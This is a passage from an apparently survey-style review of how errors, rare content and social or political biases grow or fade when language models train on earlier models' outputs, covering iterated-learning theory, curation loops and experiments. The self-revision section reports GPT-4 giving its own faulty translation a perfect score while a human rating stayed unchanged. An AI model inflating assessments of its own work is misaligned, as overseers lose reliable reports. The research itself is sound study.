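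Passing on more data each round does not change the limit, but it greatly slows the chain's approach to it. With ten items a round, the chain needs about 290 rounds to cover half the distance to the prior. A company that passes on thousands of examples for ten rounds could still be far from the limit, with the seed flaw almost unchanged, even though under the theorem the flaw will eventually fade to its prior rate.

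A flaw may never fade if each learner sees slightly more data than the last. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that the original hypothesis can survive indefinitely if the sample size grows as the logarithm of the round number. In the two-rule example, their formula guarantees a 95% chance that the wrong rule is in use at any later round if learners see 34 items in round 1, 48 in round 10 and 62 in round 100. They present this as a way to preserve knowledge, but the mathematics applies equally to a mistake.

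The convergence theorem also requires a new learner with the same prior in every round. Chazelle and Wang recall a 1932 experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people drew an owl from memory, each copying the previous person's drawing. After 20 copies, the owl had become a cat. They point out that such experiments fail if one person makes every drawing, because that person remembers the original.

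Restarted training is close to the version with new people, because every round starts from a fresh copy of the original model. Continued training is more like having one person take every turn. If a Bayesian learner repeatedly updates on data generated from its own beliefs, its belief in the wrong rule stays the same on average, and each lineage eventually becomes certain of one rule or the other. If a learner continues this way after reaching a probability of 0.63 for the wrong rule, its belief is no longer pulled back toward the original prior of 0.2, and it ends up certain of the wrong rule in 63% of lineages.

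### When learners choose the likeliest hypothesis

Learners can exaggerate their prior if they choose the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling. Suppose each learner in the two-rule example sees two items. If one is wrong and the other right, they cancel out and leave only the prior. A learner that samples then adopts the wrong rule 20% of the time, but one that chooses the most likely rule never does. Choosing the most likely rule lowers the wrong rule's long-run probability from 0.2 to 0.05.

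The exaggeration depends on ambiguous data. In this example, if each learner sees only one item, that item always outweighs the prior, so the learner adopts the rule it favors. The probability of the wrong rule then settles at 0.5, well above its prior probability.

Griffiths and Kalish analyse a case with two languages that agree on part of the data. If the languages agree on half of it and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, learners who choose the most likely language end up with the one they initially favour about 95% of the time, whether their initial preference for it is 51% or 90%. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* likewise argues that weak learning biases may be enough to produce nearly universal features of human languages. A small bias in a language model could therefore have a large effect, provided that much of its training data fits several hypotheses equally well.

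Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied this theory to language models and added a filter. In each round, a model learns from its predecessor's data, the filter removes hypotheses that fail at some task, and the model generates new data from the likeliest remaining hypothesis. Their main proposition is that, after enough rounds, the models settle on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior among those that pass the filter.

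A check that removes one flaw can therefore promote another. Suppose a model's prior is 50% for vague answers, 30% for clear wrong ones and 20% for clear right ones. Under this theory, a check that rejects only vague answers would leave clear wrong ones as the most likely, and repeated rounds would make them dominant. If the check also rejected wrong answers, clear right ones would become dominant, even though they began with the lowest prior. Ren and colleagues call amplification a double-edged sword because it can strengthen a useful tendency but also eliminate one of two good ways of answering because its prior was slightly lower.

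In the proposition, "enough" rounds can mean many rounds. Ren and colleagues explain that a larger sample gives the evidence more weight and the prior less, so each model stays closer to its predecessor. In the two-rule example with ten items a round, a learner that chooses the most likely hypothesis has only a 0.16% chance per round of abandoning the wrong rule. The peak may also be a local one, so the process can stop at a hypothesis other than the one with the highest prior probability.

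Ren and colleagues argue that a language model working from examples in its prompt behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner. They acknowledge that training often stops before a model has fully learned its data, and that common methods rank outputs instead of excluding hypotheses. They still expected the same trends, and largely found them in tests on language models.

### Selection by users and filters

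Selecting which outputs the next model trains on can make a flaw grow, even if every model copies its training data perfectly. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public data set JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues studied what happens when each new model learns from such choices.

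In their theory, a user sees K outputs and chooses one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is a score, or reward, for how much users like the output. If K is very large, the share p of any output x changes by

p_next(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / average of e^r.

The fraction on the right is the copying factor. Suppose users are 20% more likely to choose the wrong temperature formula, perhaps because it comes with a more confident explanation. Its share would rise from 0.5% to 3% after ten rounds, 54% after 30 and 98% after 50. As the flaw becomes common, it raises the average, so the copying factor falls towards 1 and the growth levels off.

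Selection is weaker with fewer options. With K options, a share can never grow more than K-fold in a round. If users prefer a rare output by 20%, its share grows by about 14% a round with four options and 9% with two.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that under repeated selection, the probability of everything except the best-liked outputs in the starting distribution goes to zero. Outputs that users like equally keep their original proportions to each other, so the seed data continues to matter there. For example, if users can't tell which temperature formula is right and like both explanations equally, the wrong formula keeps its starting ratio to the right one indefinitely.

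The formula also connects selection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a penalty with strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. In the limit of large K, t rounds of selection and ordinary supervised training give the same result as such reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1 and 100 rounds to β = 0.01, so adding rounds has the same effect as gradually removing the penalty, even if no developer decides to remove it.

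Fresh data can limit the effect. Ferbach and colleagues mix selected outputs with data from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data. They prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of each training set. The recurrence gives the same threshold in the worst case, where g = K, because g(1 − h) must stay below 1. With four options (K = 4) and selected outputs making up one sixth of each training set, no output can become more than 2.5 times as common as in the reference, so a flaw present in 0.5% of the reference data could reach at most 1.25%.

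Such a large share of fresh data is needed only against extreme preferences. If users prefer a flaw by 20%, it shrinks when sound fresh data makes up a little over a sixth of the training data, however many options users see. But mixing in reference data cannot remove the flaw if that data has it too. Ferbach and colleagues show that, even with reference data mixed in, selection raises the average reward above its level in the reference, so the mixture stays tilted towards whatever users like.

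Selecting for one trait may cause a different flaw to grow. In one experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues had an image model generate 50,000 pictures a round and kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier recognised with confidence, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the classes became steadily more unequal. When two thirds of each training set were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal. A company could produce a similar skew in its instructions by keeping only the answers that a scoring model rates as clear, if that model scores some subjects higher than others.

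### Selectors who disagree

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add a second group of selectors, such as people paid by a rival company to choose bad outputs. An output's copying factor is then a weighted average of the two groups' factors. If the groups' ratings are positively correlated, the model still moves towards what ordinary users like. If the correlation is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, and the average reward for ordinary users may fluctuate or fall.

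The same formula can describe a flawed principle. Suppose a judge draws one of 16 principles at random for each selection. Fifteen favour the right temperature formula over the wrong one by 1.2 to 1, and the flawed one ("prefer the answer that sounds more certain") favours the wrong one by 5 to 1. With many options per choice and no fresh data, the wrong formula settles at 14% of the relevant answers. If two of the 16 principles have this flaw, it settles at 53%. If more than a fifth of selections use such a principle, the wrong formula takes over completely, even when most selections use principles that favour the right one. If fewer than 4% do, the wrong formula disappears. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the strength of a preference can matter as much as the number of selections that follow it.

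Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not enough to defend against malicious selection, but their lemma supports a weaker claim. It gives a lower limit for the average reward, and a negative correlation pushes that limit below the reward in the real data, but the lemma doesn't prove that the reward must fall that far. In the example with one flawed principle in 16, the wrong formula would fade if sound fresh data made up more than about 9% of each training set. Whether fresh data is enough depends on how much there is and how strongly the bad selections favour the flaw.

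*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models two selectors: the model's owner, who chooses outputs for training, and the public, who then choose which of the new model's outputs to share and keep. If both have the same favourites, everything else disappears exponentially fast. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. For example, if the owner wanted confident answers and the public wanted short ones, the surviving answers would be both confident and short. Accuracy would not affect which answers survived unless one side checked for it.

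If the owner's and the public's favourites don't overlap at all, Falahati and colleagues find that the owner decides what survives and the public can only choose among the owner's favourites. This result depends heavily on how the model combines the two selections. If both selections fully shape the next training set and each involves many options, an output's share is multiplied by the owner's factor and by the public's. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the side with the stronger preference would win, whichever side goes first.

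The paper's own experiment doesn't resolve the question. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, with an owner who wanted shorter sentences than the public did, and the average sentence length settled at about four words. That is within the owner's preferred range as the paper gives it in one place (three to four words), but not in another (one to three words).

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the owner and the public have different favourites, no process of this kind can preserve both sides' favourites, give the two sides equal influence and reach the same result from any starting data all at once. A developer who wants the first two properties must therefore accept that the result depends on the starting data, including any flaws in it.

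The theories of selection described so far treat people's tastes as independent of what the models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and finds that the loop can then settle into different final states. It identifies preference drift and loss of diversity as risks. For example, people who read many confident wrong answers might come to expect that tone and choose it more often. The flaw's copying factor would then rise as the flaw spread, instead of falling as it does when tastes are fixed.

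### Assumptions that real pipelines break

The selection theories treat each output as a separate item whose share can rise or fall on its own, and they assume that the next model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Neural networks don't learn this way, because training that makes one answer more likely also changes answers to related questions. The company's wrong formula could become a general habit of inverting fractions, which would have no share in the original distribution. Iterated learning can describe this change only if the general habit is already among the hypotheses and has a nonzero prior probability.

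Most of the theories also use a fixed preference or check, while practical filters often depend on what is already in the pool. For example, Self-Instruct's similarity filter lowers the copying factor for a flaw in familiar wording but not for one in new wording. The answer check in CoT-Self-Instruct relies on the model's most common answer, so it resembles choosing the most likely hypothesis and should strengthen the model's existing tendencies. If the model also judges its own outputs, as in some forms of preference training, the reward can change whenever the model does.

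Developers may also replace the underlying model between rounds. This changes the prior, so the new model could be less prone to a flaw that the old one tended to repeat. Ren and colleagues argue that their results require only a shared tendency, not identical priors. A shared tendency seems plausible for models trained on much the same web text, but models that all tend to give long answers won't necessarily all tend to make a particular factual mistake.

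The theorems about long-run behaviour are hard to apply to a handful of rounds. In the selection example, a flaw that would eventually take over had reached only 3% after ten rounds. In the two-rule example with ten items a round, a flaw that would eventually fall to 0.2 was still at 0.98. Researchers who stopped an experiment at that point could easily conclude that the first flaw was negligible and the second permanent.

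A developer can estimate the copying factor g by counting a flaw in the training data and again in the model's output, but one such measurement isn't enough to predict later rounds. Under selection, g changes as the flaw becomes more common. Under iterated learning, g is above 1 when the flaw is rarer than the prior would make it and below 1 when it is more common, so the same model can make a flaw more common starting from one seed set and less common starting from another.

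## Experiments on errors, rare content and language

If a model gives more wrong answers after several rounds, it may have copied an error from its training data, such as the wrong temperature formula. It may have made a new error that no training item contains. Or it may have lost a correct but uncommon item, such as the rule for converting to kelvin, and replaced it with something more familiar. Only copied errors can be prevented directly by correcting the seed data, so it matters which process an experiment measures.

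### Rare words and irregular verbs

Loss is easiest to measure in simple models whose knowledge consists of word counts. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained models that predict each word from the two before it, starting with Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each model wrote a text of 30,000 words and punctuation marks, and the next model learned from that text alone. After twelve rounds, only 20% of the original rare words remained. Le calculated that 20% would also remain if each text were a random draw of words at their frequencies in the previous text, so sampling alone explains the loss in these models. Sampling depends on a word's frequency, not its correctness, so a misspelling that occurs once should disappear as fast as a correct word that occurs once.

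A little fresh text helped more than its size suggests. When a tenth of each training text came from the book, 49% of the rare words survived, although that tenth contained only 15% of them.

Pretrained models have another source of rare words. Le also used restarted training with OPT-125m, the small Meta model used by Shumailov and colleagues. After ten rounds without fresh text, 59% of the rare words remained, compared with the 33% expected from random draws. Every round began with a copy of the original model, which could probably still produce many of the missing words. Continued training starts each round from the previous round's model, so it lacks this source. With 30% fresh text, on research abstracts written after OPT's original training, restarted lineages gave rare words a probability about 1.6 times lower than models trained only on human text did, and continued lineages gave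 them one about 2.3 times lower.

Filters can make the loss much worse. When Le kept only the half of OPT's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, rare-word coverage fell to 5%, compared with 57% for a random half. A filter that favoured rare words helped the word-count models keep 56% of them instead of 20%, but those models became worse at predicting human text than models trained without a filter. The filter had also kept the errors around the rare words, since a filter based only on frequency can't separate unusual facts from one-off mistakes.

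*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tracked rare grammar in two larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights). The experiment used restarted training for ten rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts. The researchers repeated each condition five times with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices.

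With no filter, irregular English verb forms declined by 42.7%. Uncommon forms declined first. By the third round, "wringed" was replacing "wrung", while "went" still appeared in 94% of suitable contexts in the tenth round. A model that has lost an irregular form can produce an error like "wringed" by applying the regular rule, even if the seed text never contained it. German and Turkish also became more regular.

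Sentence types disappeared in a similar order. The researchers tracked 50 types, split them into quarters by frequency, and measured how much variety remained in each. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety and the most common kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 rounds on average, compared with 8.7 for basic ones such as subject-verb-object sentences.

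### Whether a cleaner seed changes the end point

The same experiment tested whether better seed text leads to a better result after ten rounds. The researchers compared a natural seed of 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, with a regular seed of the same size that they generated from an artificial grammar. In the regular seed, every verb followed consistent patterns and no word had an irregular form.

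To compare the lineages, the researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For each pair of sentences, they calculated a distance in meaning, based on who does what to whom, and a distance in form, based on how many changes turn one grammatical pattern into the other. For example, "Anna sent a parcel to Tom" and "The nurse handed a towel to the patient" are close in meaning, because in both someone passes something to someone else, and they have the same grammatical pattern. The score is the rank correlation between the two distances across many pairs. It is 0 if the distances are unrelated and 1 if both put the pairs in the same order. Human-written text scores about 0.43.

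In LLaMA-2, the score for the lineage with the natural seed rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in round 3, then fell to 0.31 by round 10. With the regular seed, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The gap between the two lineages narrowed from 0.11 at the start to 0.07 in round 3 and 0.02 in round 10. Because the score also rose early with the regular seed, the removal of irregularities from messy human text can't fully explain the rise. The researchers attribute it to the models' bias toward patterns that are easy to learn, which first makes language more orderly and later removes useful distinctions.

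A cleaner seed thus gave a real advantage for several rounds but almost none after ten. This fits the theory that a chain of learners converges to its prior, but it doesn't show where the chain ends. The score with the natural seed was still falling, from 0.38 in round 7 to 0.31 in round 10, so neither lineage had clearly settled. *SIGMA* (2026) supports the idea of a slow decline. It ran restarted training for 50 rounds, with some real text in each, and found that output variety kept shrinking mildly.

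Also, the regular seed was clean only in its grammar. An instruction to multiply by 9/5 has the same sentence structure as one to multiply by 5/9, so the score wouldn't reflect the difference. The experiment supports a claim about linguistic structure, but factual errors may behave differently.

How the researchers filtered the passages in each round mattered more than the seed. They compared using no filter with two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. Keeping a random 70% made no difference, and the score still fell to 0.33. Keeping the best 70% held it at 0.48. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, chose the best passages by scoring whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent with each other, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Keeping the best passages also reduced the loss of irregular verb forms from 42.7% to 15.3%. The benefit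 remained when Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, did the scoring.

None of those three tests checks a passage against outside facts. A clear, consistent explanation of the wrong temperature formula could pass all three, and the filter might favour it over a muddled explanation of the right one. Checking answers with an outside verifier is a different intervention.

Human data can have a more lasting effect if it enters every round. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, studied this with posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of one of four small models on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added synthetic and new human texts to the pool. They divided the human data into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two lineages of 20 rounds on each group, one with an eighth of the added text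 synthetic and the other with a quarter.

They then looked for properties of the human text that predicted how much quality and variety the synthetic text lost. Better-written human text predicted smaller losses of both. Text that covered a wider range of meanings predicted a smaller loss of quality, but text with more varied wording predicted larger losses of both quality and variety. This may be because a model can learn a wide range of subjects from examples with similar wording, while highly varied wording gives it few examples of each expression. The results are correlations between groups of texts, so they don't prove that rewriting a particular data set would have the same effect. Another limitation is that an AI judge supplied the quality ratings.

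The properties of human text from one website mainly affected what models wrote in that site's style. They had little influence on what models wrote in the style of another site, even when the models trained on both. Good encyclopedia articles may therefore do little to protect a model's social media posts from decline. On one set of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. Losses grew with the synthetic share until it reached about half, then leveled off.

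### Habits and skills that move in opposite directions

An average across features can hide growth in one and loss in another. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, used continued training with five models, ranging in size from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion), over eleven generations, including the original model. Each model wrote 3,000 short texts and then trained on them, with no human text added. Liu chose 17 features of the writing in advance and counted them.

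In GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more frequent. Hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44% and em-dashes by 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, parentheses by 57%, passive verbs by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. The text looked more sophisticated by common measures, with longer words and larger sentence trees, but it lost many sentence structures.

The rise in connecting words amounts to about 8.5% a round, or a copying factor of about 1.085, although no user or filter selected for them. A slight verbal habit in seed data could grow in the same way, depending on how the developer samples text. Liu used a temperature of 0.9, excluded unlikely words and penalised repetition. In shorter runs with plain sampling, the group of features that includes connecting words and hedges shrank by about 11%. With tighter sampling than in the main experiment, almost every feature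 declined.

Liu proposes that features disappear faster when they require more nested grammatical relations. By Liu's count, "however" needs none, a passive verb needs two, and a subjunctive needs three. Across the five models, the number of relations had a correlation of 0.54 with how fast features declined, compared with 0.225 for the features' original frequency. When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text in every round instead, the correlation with the number of relations was almost zero (0.039), so further training alone doesn't explain the pattern.

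The evidence for this rule is weaker in single models. In GPT-2, the correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant. Three shorter GPT-2 runs with different random seeds gave correlations between 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.42 in the main run at the same point. Individual features also behaved differently across models. Question marks became 44% more common in Pythia-1.4B but declined in GPT-2, though the decline was probably exaggerated because all the prompts were openings of statements. The experiment gives good evidence that some features grow while others decline, but a developer couldn't use it to predict whether a particular feature would grow or decline in a particular run.

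The gap between a model's strong and weak skills can also widen, even when the training answers are correct. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write new training questions and used a stronger model to check and standardise the answers. They used restarted training with accumulation. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B got better at skills it already had, such as answering questions about money, but worse at its weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

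Copied wrong answers are an unlikely explanation, because the stronger model had checked the answers. Luo and colleagues instead blame the choice of questions, because a model left alone writes too many about subjects it already handles well. A developer who looked only at overall scores might not notice a decline in one skill. With ordinary Self-Instruct data, a smaller Llama model's overall accuracy on the same kind of problems rose slightly, from 75.3% to 76.2%.

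### New factual errors

Models add many factual errors in a single step of generation. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a method for writing new documents from real ones. An AI judge found factual errors in 15.1% of synthetic documents from a smaller version of the method and in 8.7% of those from a version with five times as much seed data. Real documents contained fewer errors than either, so more seed data reduced new errors but didn't eliminate them.

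At such rates, new errors would far outnumber the one-in-200 mistakes in the company's seed data, though scattered errors are harder for a model to learn than one consistent rule. The figures cover only one step, so they don't measure how many of the new errors the next model would repeat.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, measured factual accuracy over more than ten rounds. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and synthetic continuations, and asked it questions about history, geography, religion and general facts. When a quarter or half of the text was synthetic, accuracy fell while the model still gave fluent answers in the right format. When all of it was synthetic, the output eventually became gibberish.

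One question asked what the Spanish wanted in America, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés. In the run with a quarter synthetic text, the model at first answered correctly that they wanted to expand Spanish territory. By round 6 it had switched to "escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 0.94, and it gave the same wrong answer in rounds 10 and 12. On a question about ancient India, the model in the same run was wrong at the start, right in rounds 1 to 6 and wrong again by round 11.

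The training text was general Wikipedia prose, so the model probably lost or confused these facts instead of copying the wrong answers. The examples call for some caution because every run should have started from the same model, but in the published answers to the Cortés question, the fully synthetic run starts with the wrong answer and the other two start with the right one. The paper also reports that relevant training text slows the decline. When the researchers replaced general Wikipedia text with passages about religion, accuracy on questions about religion fell by about 0.05 percentage points a round instead of 0.84.

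New errors are easier to see in retelling chains, in which a model rewrites a text, then rewrites its own version, and so on. No training takes place, and researchers can compare each version with the original. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version after ten round trips through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

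Facts survived translation through French, German and Dutch much better than through Thai, perhaps because the models had seen more text in those languages. In a chain with four intermediate languages and two models, only about 5% of the facts still matched the original after ten cycles. Stricter instructions and a lower temperature each reduced the damage. With the temperature close to zero, translation through French lost a few facts in the first two cycles and then remained stable. The early mistakes also remained, because a model that translates consistently keeps reproducing them.

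Such changes can be systematic. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as models passed them on. Tendencies that were negligible in a single output could add up and pull texts towards particular end states. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length.

Errors persist more easily in a retelling chain than in most training because each version is the only source for the next. In training, a model learns from thousands of items, and others may state the same fact correctly. The results apply more directly to pipelines that repeatedly rewrite the same documents, where an early error becomes part of the source text.

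### Errors that models copy

To test whether models copy errors, researchers need to know which false statements were in the training data. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer to a direct question 95.8% to 100% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, their false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. If few of the new training items contain the direct question, a later round of training might therefore pick up much less of the error than a direct test suggests.

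The same researchers tested a misleading claim about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the false posts still said people had been arrested for arson, even when they no longer repeated the inflated number. The misleading wording could also produce this claim when the training posts gave a count of only 24. Someone who searched the synthetic data for the false number could conclude that the error had faded when its main message remained.

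Tian and Rizoiu stopped after one round of training. No experiment seems to have planted a false fact or a wrong reasoning step and followed it through successive generations of models.

Le's second experiment comes close, because it followed facts that became false. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. Some of the people moved between rounds, so fresh text gave their new city, but synthetic text could still give an old one. When 40% of people moved each time and 30% of the text was fresh, restarted lineages gave a former city for 8% of people and continued lineages for 21%, averaged over rounds 6 to 10.

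Some of those answers probably named a former city by chance. The average person had moved about three times by that stage, so a model guessing among the 50 cities would name a former one about 6% of the time. The 8% for restarted training is only slightly above that rate, while the 21% for continued training is far above it. Copied errors were still a minority of all errors in the continued lineages, which named the right city for 28% of people and a city where the person had never lived for about half.

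Continued training also preserved correct facts better than restarting did. When nobody moved, continued lineages gave the right city for 65% of people and restarted ones for 19%. A company that uses continued training should expect its models to retain more of what they learned early on, whether right or wrong. With the research abstracts, however, continued training lost more rare words, which suggests that the result depends on where the knowledge came from. Restarted training returns to the original model, which already had some knowledge of the rare words, but the invented facts existed only in the new training data.

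Restarting training from the original model should suppress the company's wrong temperature formula more than it suppresses a false statement about an invented person, because the original model probably knows the right formula. But Le's fresh text contradicted outdated facts in every round. If nothing in the company's later data corrected the formula, the mistake could last longer than an outdated city did.

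### Models that grade their own revisions

A model that checks its own work can reward its errors. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. Each model wrote an answer, then criticised and revised it for up to ten steps. It kept a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score.

In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that were four months old and no longer had diabetes. Its translation described four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes". On a scale where 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst score, a human rater and GPT-4 both gave the translation −11. After two revisions, it still described non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's own score had risen to 0.

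Xu and colleagues had one graduate student rate 50 Yoruba translations from the start of the process and 50 from the end. On average, GPT-4's scores were 8.1 points higher than the student's at first and 14.6 points higher after ten steps. Gemini's gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The translations did not measurably improve by the student's ratings, although self-revision made the models' writing more fluent.

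This experiment didn't change the models' weights, so it doesn't show an error growing over rounds of training. It also used older models and languages they handled poorly. But GPT-4 gave the faulty sentence about the rats a perfect score, so if a developer had used its scores to select training data, that sentence would have gone into the next round.

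## Experiments on social and political bias

A data set can be biased even if it contains no false sentences, so researchers measure rates, such as how often a model labels the person in a picture as female, and track them from one round of training to the next. Whether a bias has grown depends on what the model is compared with, because a model can show more bias than its predecessor but less than the seed data.

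### Labels, toxicity and quotation marks

In 2022, Taori and Hashimoto ran three experiments to test their theorem that good calibration limits drift. The training pool grew by 5,000 items a round. In the two image experiments, the latest model labelled either half or 80% of the new items and people labelled the rest. They trained a new model on the whole pool each round, so this was restarted training with accumulation.

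The first experiment used small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Half of the pictures showed dogs, nine times as many as any other kind, which could easily have led a model to label too many pictures as dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved because the pool of training pictures grew from 50,000 to 500,000. When Taori and Hashimoto trained each model on only 50,000 pictures from the pool, the skew towards dogs rose more, so the growing amount of data accounts for part of the stability.

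The second experiment used photographs of people doing things such as cooking, and the model had to name the activity and the people and objects involved. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities with mostly female subjects, where 70% of the people overall were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these activities as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half, although in the 50% case people had still provided 60,000 of the 100,000 labels in the pool. Labels for activities with mostly male subjects became more male, so the total count of women and men might have changed little even as the stereotypes grew stronger.

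The two loops differed before any model labelled data for another. The first dog classifier predicted dogs at close to the right rate, while the first model in the gender experiment was off by 20 points. The theorem allows a drift of up to five times that starting error, or 100 points, when the model supplies 80% of the new labels, and up to twice the error, or 40 points, when it supplies half. Starting from 70%, an increase of either size would pass the maximum of 100%.

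The dog classifier was so well calibrated even though it always output its most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with the conjecture that classifiers trained until they fit almost every example tend to reproduce the training data's mix of labels on pictures they can't tell apart, much as if they were sampling.

In the third experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences from the web and wrote 80% of the new items in each round. The researchers compared two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most likely tokens, in this case those that together held 90% of the probability. Beam search looks for the most probable whole completion, here by keeping the ten best candidates at each step.

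With sampling, an automatic classifier rated 14.5% of completions as toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. With beam search, the figure fell by about three points to 11.5%. Both were well below the 23% in the human data. Quotation marks, which were common in repetitive output, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per completion with beam search, exceeding the limit estimated from the theorem. With sampling, they rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Because beam search favours likely outputs, one would expect it to reduce toxicity, which most completions lacked, and to increase quotation marks, which were already common.

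Taori and Hashimoto also found a way to stabilise beam search. They trained GPT-2 for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, and the count of quotation marks ended at 0.8 instead of 5.7. But the longer training made the model much worse at predicting unseen text, raising its perplexity from 32 to 599.

### Political leaning in GPT-2

A balanced seed set does not guarantee that later models will be balanced. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) started with 1,518 US news articles, a third each from outlets that the rating organisation AllSides rates as left, centre and right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the articles, had it generate the same number of new ones, trained the next model on those and continued for ten rounds. Each new article consisted of GPT-2's continuations of passages from an original article. The researchers used a separate classifier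 to label the political leaning of each new article.

Before any fine-tuning, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist, leaving about 5% left-leaning. After GPT-2 was trained on the balanced human articles, 53.7% of its articles were right-leaning. That share reached 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at roughly a third, so right-leaning articles mostly replaced left-leaning ones. The seed articles did not have this skew, but GPT-2 already produced few left-leaning articles before it was trained on them.

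The generation method probably contributed too. Wang, Wu and colleagues had the model pick the most likely token at every step to make the experiment repeatable. Like beam search, this favours whatever is already common, so the experiment can't show how much the leaning would have grown with plain sampling.

The scores for later rounds are also hard to trust. One original article explained why Donald Trump would find it difficult to soften his position on immigration. The fourth-round version kept repeating that the president was "a man of action", and the classifier gave it a 99.5% probability of leaning right. Much of the tenth-round version was the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of leaning right. The classifier was trained on human journalism, so there is little reason to think it can judge the political leaning of incoherent text.

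Including human articles in the training data reduced the bias. When the researchers included a random tenth of the originals in every round, 41.9% of articles leaned right after ten rounds. When they kept all earlier data, 42.7% did. Both figures were below the first model's 53.7% but above the 33% that a balanced model would have produced. Longer training, which had worked for Taori and Hashimoto, slowed the rise only in the early rounds and made the text worse.

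In another version of the experiment, all 1,518 seed articles came from centrist outlets. Keeping a tenth of them in every round preserved the quality of the text, but the share of centrist articles rose from 72.9% for the first model to 88.2%. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this amplification, although every model was still less skewed than the entirely centrist seed set. The seed articles they kept seem to have pulled later models towards their own bias, as Turgeman and Tirer's proof would suggest.

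The centrist experiment supports one of the paper's broader claims, that bias can grow without model collapse. The researchers also looked for evidence inside the models. Out of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed in step with bias, and 1,033 had weights that changed in step with text quality. Only 389 were in both groups, which the researchers take as a sign of different mechanisms, but that is close to the overlap of about 363 expected from two random groups of those sizes.

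They also present a simulation in which bias grows even with very large samples. It repeatedly fits a curve to samples from the previous curve, weighting each sample by its density under that curve. The curve drifts towards the skew of the original "pre-training" data and becomes narrower. This weighting effectively squares the distribution in each round, as does sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Without the weights, the curve stayed where it was, so the simulation illustrates the effect of favouring likely outputs rather than of training on model output alone.

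### Gender and occupation

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, argue that bias grows while a model still works well, which would make it easy for the model's developer to miss. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. They didn't balance the genders, and about nine in ten nurses in the test biographies are women. The trained model then wrote new biographies to replace the old ones as training data, and the process ran for five rounds.

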